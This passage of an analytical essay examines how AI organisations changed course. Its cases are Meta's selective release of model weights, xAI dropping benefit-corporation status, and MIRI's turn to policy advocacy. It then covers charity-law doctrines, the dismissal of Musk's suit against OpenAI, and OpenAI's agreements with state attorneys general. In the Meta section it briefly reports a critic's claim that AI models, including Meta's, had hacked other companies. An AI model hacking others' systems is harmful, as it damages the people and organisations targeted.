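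He partly kept that promise. On 10 August he published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open AI, and Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also promised to release a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releasing models. The larger model came out nine weeks later, on 15 October. It runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which few people own, though several online services also offer it. Its licence is more restrictive than open-source licences normally are. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free.

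Three days before that release, Meta had introduced two better models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable so far. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's own online service, but only subscribers to its coding tool, Muse Code, get Muse Wonder Full. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Meta would not say whether it would open either of them. Alexandr Wang, who runs Superintelligence Labs, told her, "We're still committed to open source."

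By late 2026, Meta was releasing the weights of some models but not those of its best ones. Safety could explain this, since the most capable models are the most dangerous in the wrong hands and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. But Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April and released the weights of a later version in October. If the April model was too dangerous to release, the same concern should have applied to the later one. Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training, which may have reduced the danger, although people who have a model's weights can often train such safeguards away.

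Money explains the pattern at least as well as safety does. Zuckerberg's argument in 2024 depended on Meta not selling access to its models. Meta now sells that access, which gives it an obvious reason to charge for its newest model and give away an older one. Meta could make the safety explanation more convincing by publishing the criteria its board approves for open release and showing that Muse Spark Open meets them but Muse Wonder does not.

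Critics disagree about where Meta has gone wrong. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, worries about what Meta is building. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes him asking why Meta thinks anyone could control something "exponentially smarter", after AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies. From his point of view, a return to open release is no improvement. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has long opposed Meta's business, called the August essay self-serving but agreed with its defence of open AI. Matt Lane, the group's senior policy counsel, told the newspaper that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

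Meta may never have had a mission of openness to drift from. The company had said publicly that openness suited its business, and a careful reader of the 2024 letter could have predicted that Meta would become less open once it started selling access. Developers who built products on Llama relied on a policy whose commercial conditions Zuckerberg had spelled out.

But self-interest doesn't rule out a sincere purpose. While Meta had no models to sell, releasing them served both its business and the public purpose Zuckerberg described, so no one could tell from its conduct which mattered more. Once the two conflicted, Meta kept back the models it could charge most for. It still gave away a large and expensive one, which OpenAI and Anthropic didn't do with their leading models, but this may also have helped Meta by weakening competitors who sell similar models.

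The better objection to Meta draws on Zuckerberg's own warning in August against a few companies controlling superintelligence. If he is right, Meta adds to that danger whenever it keeps its best model to itself. Meta could answer that someone has to pay for the next model and that a delay of some months does little harm. That would be a reasonable case for delayed release, but Meta would need to say how long the delay will be, and so far it has promised nothing about Muse Wonder.

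Meta's formal purpose has hardly been disputed. The company promises "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which it can offer through a closed app used by billions of people. Openness was one way to pursue that goal, and Meta's commitment to it was always conditional.

### xAI's benefit-corporation status

xAI changed course less publicly than Meta. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's stated aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". As a benefit corporation, xAI also had some legal duties, including publishing a yearly report on its effects.

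On 9 May 2024, xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. It filed the change with Nevada's secretary of state but did not announce it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public purpose. CNBC found the filing and reported it in August 2025, more than fifteen months later, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

The change went largely unnoticed. In May 2025, a year later, Fortune (2025) still gave xAI, alongside Anthropic, as an example of an AI company that was a benefit corporation. xAI's own lawyers described it that way in a court filing the same month. The company did not answer questions about why it made the change, so there is no stated reason to assess.

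A defender of xAI could say that the change was public from the day it was filed, because anyone can look up a Nevada company. The company's better-known purpose, understanding the universe, didn't depend on its legal form, and an ordinary company can do more good than a benefit corporation. Musk also controlled xAI before and after the change, so it may not have affected any of the company's decisions.

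The lawyers' mistake gives this defence some support. They would probably have noticed that the status was gone if it had affected how xAI made decisions, so their error suggests that it had never mattered much inside the company. If so, xAI did not drift when it gave up the status, because its conduct had never followed from it. The error also supports critics who accuse xAI of hypocrisy because they think it used the status only to look good.

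But the change might have mattered to people outside the company. After giving up the status, xAI built a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and ran it partly on gas turbines. Local residents complained about the pollution, and in 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue. A company with a stated duty to benefit society and the environment would have had to account for the pollution in its yearly report. There is no evidence that xAI dropped the status to avoid this. But neighbours who thought the company still had that duty could not have known to ask for another commitment in its place.

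Drift depends on what a company does, so keeping quiet about a harmless change doesn't make it a departure from purpose. Disclosure still has practical value because it gives employees, investors and the public an early chance to object, and it forces the company to give reasons that others can check. When a company says nothing, outsiders have good grounds to trust its next promise less.

The timing of the change makes xAI's silence look worse. While Musk was asking a court to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose, his own company dropped a public commitment it had made the year before. This suggests that he placed little value on such commitments when they bound him, though it has no bearing on whether his complaint about OpenAI was correct.

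xAI has since changed hands twice. It merged with Musk's social media company, X, in March 2025 and did not take up benefit-corporation status again. SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. WIRED reported before SpaceX's stock-market listing that several AI safety groups had signed a letter warning that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the merged company. Its authors were appealing to the people who now had some influence. SpaceX listed in June, so by late 2026 xAI was one part of a rocket company with public shareholders and no special duty to the public. The two mergers changed far more about who controls xAI and what it is for than the filing of 2024, and they happened in full view.

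### MIRI's turn from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed direction more sharply than any of these companies, and has explained the change at much greater length. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. It now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building such AI.

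MIRI first reversed course around 2003. In an update from January 2024, it explains that its founders had assumed a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community of people interested in the risks from AI. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and from 2017 it focused on a new research programme that involved more engineering.

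In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that that programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back its alignment research around that time, and in 2023 moved towards raising awareness and studying AI governance.

MIRI gave two reasons for the move. It had come to think researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment before someone built a dangerous system. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about politics, because the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss human extinction. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on TIME magazine's website for a week, and at a US Senate forum the majority leader asked attendees for their estimates of the chance of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public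 communication and policy change as the new top priority. A month later, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

These reasons have some weaknesses. MIRI was judging its own success when it cited the public's response to its publicity as grounds for doing more. A magazine article can also attract many readers without bringing an international treaty any closer. But the new plan only had to be more promising than the alternatives. MIRI said that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. An organisation mainly concerned with raising money probably wouldn't tell its donors that.

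MIRI's announcement also included an objection from one of its staff. The dissenter thought research was still what MIRI did best, and wanted it to do technical work that would help regulators, such as developing safety standards. They thought persuading AI companies and scientists was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Events have partly supported this view. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI, but those laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and fall far short of a worldwide halt.

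Readers of the announcement raised other objections. One predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence but succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research. Another warned that movements that seek converts usually drift far from their original mission. This is a reasonable worry about a group that now needs broad support, and Duleba's statement makes it possible to check. The warning would be correct if MIRI asked only for what its allies found comfortable while still believing that nothing short of a shutdown would work. There was no sign of this in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book that argues for a halt.

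MIRI says its goal has always been to make sure that "the long-term future goes well". That goal is as conveniently broad as OpenAI's, but MIRI admits in the same document what it first set out to do and that it was mistaken. It says the founders saw building AI quickly as a means to a good future and dropped that plan when they stopped believing it would lead to one. This is MIRI's own account, written more than twenty years later, so papers from 2000 would be better evidence of what the founders wanted.

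The 2023 change is easier to classify, and is the clearest strategic change of the four cases. MIRI kept its purpose of preventing a catastrophe and replaced a method that it thought had failed, so this was not goal succession. A sceptic could still suspect that MIRI, like the March of Dimes in some people's view, found itself new work when it might have closed and left research to others. MIRI's conduct counts somewhat against that suspicion, since it often sent job applicants to Redwood Research, another research group, and had helped set up office space for such groups.

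MIRI was open about its reasons, but it may still be wrong. If alignment turns out to be solvable, MIRI will have given up useful research when it was most needed, and its supporters will be able to identify the judgment that was wrong. Nobody can do the same for xAI, because it gave no reasons.

### The four changes compared

The last column of the table needs careful reading. Google, Meta and xAI each gained money or freedom from their changes. That is a reason to examine their explanations closely, but an organisation can profit from a change that also serves its purpose.

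| Organisation | What changed | Notice given | Reasons published | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flat bans on weapons and some surveillance gave way to case-by-case judgment | Announced new principles without mentioning the lost bans | General ones about technology and competition, none specific to weapons | Google, which can take on more defence work |
| Meta | It keeps its best models closed and releases others | A warning in July 2025, about eight months before the first closed Muse model | Safety in 2025, but none for keeping Muse Wonder closed | Meta, which can charge for its best models |
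| xAI | It gave up benefit-corporation status | A state filing that the press found fifteen months later | None | xAI and its owners, who shed a reporting duty |
| MIRI | Policy and communication replaced technical research as its main work | Reported the research failure in 2020 and explained the 2023 change in January 2024 | Detailed, with a staff member's dissent | Nobody obvious financially, though MIRI gained a new role |

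## How courts decide whether a charity has left its purpose

Google, Meta and xAI answer mainly to public opinion for their changes of course, because nobody gave them money to use for charity. OpenAI and MIRI did receive such money. When someone accuses a charity of leaving its purpose, an American court has to settle several questions, usually in this order:

- What purpose binds the charity's assets?
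- Does the person suing have standing, the legal right to bring this claim?
- Did they sue in time?
- Does the new use of the assets fall within the purpose?
- If it doesn't, did anyone with the power to approve the change do so?

If a claim fails on standing or timing, the court rejects it without deciding whether the charity did anything wrong. These rules are mostly state law. The main cases below come from California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and a federal court relied on California law when Elon Musk sued the company.

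### What purpose binds the assets

From 1914, the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons trained osteopaths, who pay special attention to muscles, bones and treatment by hand. In 1961, most of its trustees decided to drop "osteopathic" from the name and seek approval as an ordinary medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. A trial court dismissed the case, but the three won their appeal to the California Supreme Court in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964).

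The majority trustees relied on the college's articles of incorporation, which allowed it to teach subjects that "may in the future pertain" to health. The court read that phrase together with the preceding words, which set up an osteopathic college, and concluded that the college could teach ordinary medicine only as far as this helped to train osteopaths. The three trustees also said that the college had raised donations by presenting itself to the public as osteopathic.

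California's attorney general had already reviewed the change and decided not to act because the change would not be "detrimental to the public interest". The court called this test "clearly incorrect". A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would do the public just as much good.

The court sent the case back for a trial on whether the new teaching would really differ from the old. It had to assume that everything in the complaint was true, so it didn't find that the college had broken its trust.

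A charity therefore can't release assets it already holds from their original purpose by amending its articles. Montgomery (2021), a lawyer's letter to the California Department of Justice, describes a hospital charity in Riverside that amended its articles after a business deal in 1997. The amendments had to meet the attorney general's conditions on the assets the charity held before the deal.

For Musk's gifts to OpenAI, this makes the 2015 certificate more important than the 2018 mission statement. The certificate helps him only a little, because it qualifies its promise of open-source technology and does not forbid a for-profit subsidiary.

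### Who may sue

In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court held that a charity's trustees, as well as the attorney general, may sue to enforce a charitable trust. An attorney general has many other duties and might not hear about misconduct, while trustees are well placed to notice it. There are also few trustees, so letting them sue would not expose charities to many claims. One judge dissented, pointing out that the statute named only the attorney general and that people had relied for ten years on an earlier decision that nobody else could sue.

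California later extended the right to some donors. In a 2005 case, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the foundation's terms. UCLA took the money but did not hire a qualified surgeon, and the court let the foundation sue.

Other people who care about a charity often can't sue over how it is run. In a case reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, current students, former students who had donated, and an heir of a man who had left money to Yale University sued the university. A Connecticut appeal court held that none of them had standing. The California Court of Appeal (2022) likewise turned away a group within Narcotics Anonymous that accused the trustee of the organisation's intellectual property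 of breaching its duties.

Directors are in a stronger position. Nonprofit Issues (2023) reports a California Supreme Court ruling that a director keeps her standing to sue over a breach of duty even if the board declines to re-elect her. Otherwise, a majority could end a lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, six years before he sued, so he had to rely on his position as a donor. He benefited greatly because the court applied California's rule, which is more generous to donors than Delaware's.

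### Whether the new use falls within the purpose

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1977, involved facts unusually close to what OpenAI once planned. A Catholic charity had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971, when the hospital was struggling financially, the charity leased it to a business for 25 years, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later. The charity planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city.

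The attorney general objected that the charity existed to run a hospital. The charity replied that its articles listed several purposes, including medical treatment and "acts of Christian charity", and that free clinics served both.

The trial court approved the lease, but the appeal court ruled against the charity. It found that nearly every clause of the charity's articles, starting with its name, centred on a hospital, and that none mentioned clinics. It also considered that the charity had run a hospital without a break for over forty years, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and asked the public for donations towards it. The court held that the charity could use some of its income for clinics, as it had before, but could not give up its primary purpose and keep the assets.

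The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were a good use of money. They asked only "whether that purpose is authorized by the articles".

The court was equally strict about payments to insiders. The order of nuns that had staffed the hospital claimed $16 million for past work, and the charity settled by promising $200 a month to each of the order's 129 nuns aged over 70, or $309,600 a year. The court held the agreement invalid because the hospital had already paid what the order asked for at the time, and both sides had treated the rest of the work as a gift. Some of the pensions would also have gone to nuns who had never worked there.

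OpenAI's December 2024 plan closely resembled the hospital's lease. A commercial company would have run the original activity while the nonprofit paid for projects in fields such as health and education. Under the reasoning in *Queen of Angels*, OpenAI could not have defended the plan by showing how much good the nonprofit would do with the money.

OpenAI would have had a better answer in the wording of its certificate. The hospital's articles required the charity to operate a hospital, whereas OpenAI's stated purpose is to fund work on AI, which a nonprofit can do without running a laboratory. But grants for medicine or schools would fit that purpose only if they were related to AI. The structure OpenAI adopted in 2025 is easier to defend than either plan, because the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company that does the research.

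### Changing a purpose with a court's permission

A court can redirect a charitable gift under a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In general, the original purpose must have become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, and the donor must have had a wider charitable aim that the court can still serve. If someone had left money in 1950 solely to find a polio vaccine, a court in 1960 might have redirected what remained to research on another childhood disease, but would have been less likely to give it to an unrelated cause such as an opera house.

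Deviation is a separate doctrine for changing the administrative terms of a gift while keeping its purpose. A court may allow it when, because of circumstances the donor did not foresee, following a term would defeat or seriously harm the purpose. If a donor paid for a hospital on a street that now floods every winter, moving the hospital would be deviation, but turning it into a school would require cy-près because that changes the purpose.

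The Barnes Foundation in Pennsylvania obtained permission of this kind. Albert Barnes left it one of the world's great private collections of modern paintings, in a gallery he had built in a Philadelphia suburb, and ordered that the pictures stay where he had hung them. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. It asked the court to let it move the collection to the centre of Philadelphia, where other charities had offered to help pay for a new gallery. The judge first demanded evidence on whether the foundation could save itself by selling other property. In December 2004 he allowed the move because he concluded that no less drastic change would be enough.

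Opponents of the move thought the judge had overridden what Barnes cared about most. The location was a term the court could change if his purpose was to teach people about art, but the court ended his purpose if it was to preserve a particular arrangement in a particular building. Whether a court should allow a deviation therefore depends on the same distinction between ends and means that makes mission drift hard to identify. In a deviation case, however, a judge hears evidence and decides before the change happens.

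OpenAI's argument about capital resembles an argument for deviation. Its founders did not foresee in 2015 how much computing AGI would need, so keeping a donation-funded structure might have defeated the purpose. The argument is strong if the purpose was to build AGI, but weaker if it was the purpose stated in the certificate, because a laboratory with $130 million in donations could still have funded AI research. An argument for cy-près would be even harder to make, since OpenAI would have to show that its original purpose had become impracticable, and it maintains that it is still pursuing that purpose.

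OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general instead of asking a court for either kind of permission. A charity that abandons its purpose without permission risks losing its property. In a 1953 case before the California Supreme Court, the trial court had put a historical society in charge of the assets of a society of Los Angeles pioneers after finding that the pioneers' society had repudiated its charitable trust.

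### *Musk v. Altman* before the trial

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. His main claim was that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations. He also accused them of fraud and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. His accusations against Microsoft included helping them breach their duties.

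In December 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion until the trial, which required him to show that he was likely to win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She thought the founders' emails were some evidence that Musk had given money in return for specific commitments, but not enough for an injunction (Courthouse News, 2025). There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

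Fortune (2025) reports that the judge seemed inclined to block the conversion if Musk's gifts had created a trust, but that without one he would have no standing to challenge it. Local News Matters quotes her view that "significant and irreparable harm" results when a nonprofit uses the public's money to become a for-profit. She offered to hear the charity claim that autumn, before the rest of the case.

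Some observers saw the ruling as a partial victory for Musk. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest read the ruling to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, thought the judge seemed very sympathetic to Musk on whether OpenAI was violating the public's trust. Grundfest's reading is safer, because the judge's remarks about harm described what would follow if OpenAI had breached a trust, and she had not decided whether a trust existed.

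In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. It argued that Musk had no standing, that there was no charitable trust to enforce, and that he had brought his fraud claims too late. The judge refused in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that she narrowed the case against Microsoft to the claim that it had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

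The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what Musk had to prove. A charitable trust requires a donor who shows an intention to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had never attached a specific purpose to his money, and that he had given up any claim on it by donating through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account run by a charity, which owns the money once the donor has paid it in and takes the donor's advice on where to send it.

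The judge rejected the argument about intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She found the evidence about charitable purpose unclear. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and stay a nonprofit.

Musk's best evidence for the second condition is an email of 20 September 2017, in which he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020, including just under $10 million after he left the board. But a promise made in September 2017 can't have been a condition of money he had already given, so for most of the $38 million he needed to show that the condition was there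 from the start.

A judge deciding on summary judgment has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that wants a trial, so the refusal was not a finding that Musk was right on any of this.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Jurors heard about the founders' negotiations, Brockman's journal and Altman's dismissal in 2023, but the first question on their verdict form was about timing. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine agreed that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, as Michigan Public explains, so the judge made the decision. She adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

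The Free Press Journal gives the time limits for suing as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the cut-offs were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. He could win on either claim only if OpenAI had wronged him after the cut-off for that claim, or if he had neither known nor had good reason to know of the wrong before then.

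| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit company. Musk does not reply. |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. Musk does not reply. |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
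| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion. Musk dates the completed breach to this deal. |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues. |

Musk told the jury that his understanding of what was happening at OpenAI developed in three phases. The Ringer (2026) writes that the third phase began "conveniently" around 2022, and that his old emails and tweets suggested he had felt wronged years earlier. The jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

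The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a substantive one" and told reporters the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that there was no finding on the charitable trust. Molo is right, because the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026). They evidently did not believe Musk's account of when he learned what, but they made no finding about OpenAI's conduct.

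No court has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

Musk said at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities". That is an exaggeration, because a jury's finding about when one donor knew something doesn't bind any other court. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Even if Musk persuaded the appeals court that he had sued in time, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it.

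### Gradual change and time limits

A time limit for suing needs a starting date, and a gradual change may not have an obvious one. Suppose a society that promised free water starts charging $1 a month and raises the fee by $1 every year. A donor who sues in the first year looks petty, and the society can say the dollar pays for repairs. By the tenth year the fee is $10 and the poorest families are drinking from the river, but the donor has known about the fee for nine years. If the limit is three years from the first bill, the donor is too late. A court could treat each increase as a new wrong with its own limit, but then the donor could challenge only the last $3 of the fee.

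OpenAI's limits on Microsoft's profits changed in a similar way. The judge's order of January 2026 gives figures that outsiders previously had to guess. Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it agreed to invest in 2019, and up to $12 billion on another $2 billion in 2021. The limit on the $10 billion from January 2023 was $60 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. The three limits total $92 billion before any increase, which is close to Ebrahim's estimate of $100 billion and far below the Harvard chapter's $1.3 trillion.

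A limit that rises by 20 per cent a year doubles in about four years, so it restrains investors less each year. The point at which it stops mattering would be hard to identify.

A donor may also know that a charity has changed without knowing the terms that would show whether the change was harmful. In a draft announcement, Altman told Musk that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him the overall profit cap was "north of $250 billion" or that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. If the time limit for suing starts when a donor learns of a new structure, a charity can benefit from announcing the structure and withholding the details. Jurors could still reasonably think that Musk, a billionaire who believed Microsoft had captured OpenAI, should have asked for the details.

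There are still good reasons for time limits. Witnesses forget, and by 2026 Brockman was explaining what he had meant in a journal from 2017. Other people also make plans assuming that an arrangement is lawful. By the time Musk sued, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and hundreds of employees had accepted shares as part of their pay.

Without a time limit on suing, a donor could also wait to see whether the disputed venture succeeded. If OpenAI had failed in 2020, Musk would have had little reason to sue. After it succeeded, his expert attributed $134 billion of its value to the $38 million he gave, about 3,500 times as much. Savitt accused Musk of holding back his claims to use against a competitor. Whatever Musk's motive, letting donors wait indefinitely would reward those who held back claims for that purpose.

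A court can also rule on a charity's purpose before a breach happens. The trustees in *Holt* sued over a breach they said was about to happen, and the court held that they could seek a declaration of the college's purpose and whether the new plans would violate it. Musk could have sought a similar ruling in 2019. He might well have lost, but a court would have ruled on OpenAI's purpose before Microsoft invested most of its money.

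Time limits do the most damage when the only person able to sue is late, because that person's delay leaves the public without a remedy. Here, California's attorney general could also sue. The state allows its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which for the restructuring of March 2019 would run until March 2029. The state therefore had time to bring the case that Musk could not, but it had already settled with OpenAI in October 2025.

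## What attorneys general and benefit corporation law require

In American charity law, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, so an attorney general, unlike Musk, could challenge OpenAI's plans without having donated to it. The Delaware Department of Justice says those people are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. An attorney general can also demand documents and object to a change before it happens, which matters a great deal to a company trying to reassure investors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could therefore bargain over OpenAI's structure in a way that no donor could.

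Nobody can make an attorney general use these powers, though, and elected officials have to consider local voters, who are a small share of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit. The opening clauses of the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI praise the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state, and the first numbered commitment is to keep both headquarters there. This doesn't show that Bonta traded away anything important for jobs in San Francisco.

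### The two reviews

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. Her office hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. She wanted the public safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, and the nonprofit to keep control and get fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

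Bonta's office ran a parallel investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of work, first on the original plan and then on the revised one. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states.

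In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying fully with the law and left aside the argument over how much authority California has over a Delaware corporation. The final agreement, dated 27 October 2025, does not settle that argument either. It applies Delaware law to the directors' duties but sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

Delaware issued a statement of no objection to OpenAI's recapitalisation, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised not to object, but neither state ruled that the deal was lawful. Bonta's promise depends on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. He also reserved all his rights, so he can still act if any of that information turns out to be false.

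### The special share

The nonprofit controls the company through Class N common stock, a special class of share that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Its 26 per cent stake is held separately, in ordinary shares. While the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to change the stated public benefit, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

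The Foundation can remove directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can too, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its ordinary shares, 26 per cent of the total, against a dismissal, holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. If the dismissal passed, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

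The Class N stock can also entrench the people already in charge. The coalition cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit such powers in February 2025, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. If the directors who sit on both boards care mainly about the company, the stock protects them from Microsoft and other large investors without doing much for the mission.

California's agreement does not mention the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. The stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and came with a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, or about 17 per cent a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

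### Safety decisions

The most important condition is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when making safety and security decisions. The company's certificate of incorporation contains this rule, in the article that the company can't amend without the nonprofit's approval.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can order precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

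Other conditions are meant to make this oversight work. The company must supply the nonprofit, without charge, with the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement over what it needs. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The California agreement sets no penalty for breaking any of these conditions.

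### The ordinary duty to balance

Without its agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI's directors would have only the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, which is to balance the company's public benefit against other interests. Anthropic's directors have only this duty, because there was no charity for an attorney general to protect.

Suppose a model is ready for sale, and three more months of safety tests would cost $2 billion in lost revenue. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could release the model or wait, and a court would probably accept either decision. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not allowed to count the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders.

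Directors might still count the money by treating it as a consideration about the mission. OpenAI has argued for years that it needs capital to carry out its mission, so a director could say that the $2 billion would pay for safer models later. An outsider would need to see what the directors discussed at the time to tell whether that argument was sincere or an excuse. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasoning on important decisions, which would help.

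The ordinary duty is also hard for outsiders to monitor. Delaware requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but doesn't require it to publish the report. A company can also stop being a PBC fairly easily. Until 2020 this took the votes of two-thirds of its shares, but now its board can propose the change and a simple majority can approve it. OpenAI would also need the nonprofit's consent.

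No shareholder is known to have won a lawsuit over how a PBC's directors balanced profit against its public benefit. In the Delaware decision of July 2026, the court dismissed the shareholders' claim. The lack of successful lawsuits does not show that PBCs keep to their purposes, because the shareholders who can sue rarely have much reason to object when a company favours profit.

### What "safety and security" leaves out

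The states never fully defined "safety and security". Under California's text, the term includes everything the committee's members decide in that role, so the stricter duty applies to any issue the committee takes up. But the committee can take up only issues it hears about. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that details the committee's powers, and the contract that creates its approval right is also private.

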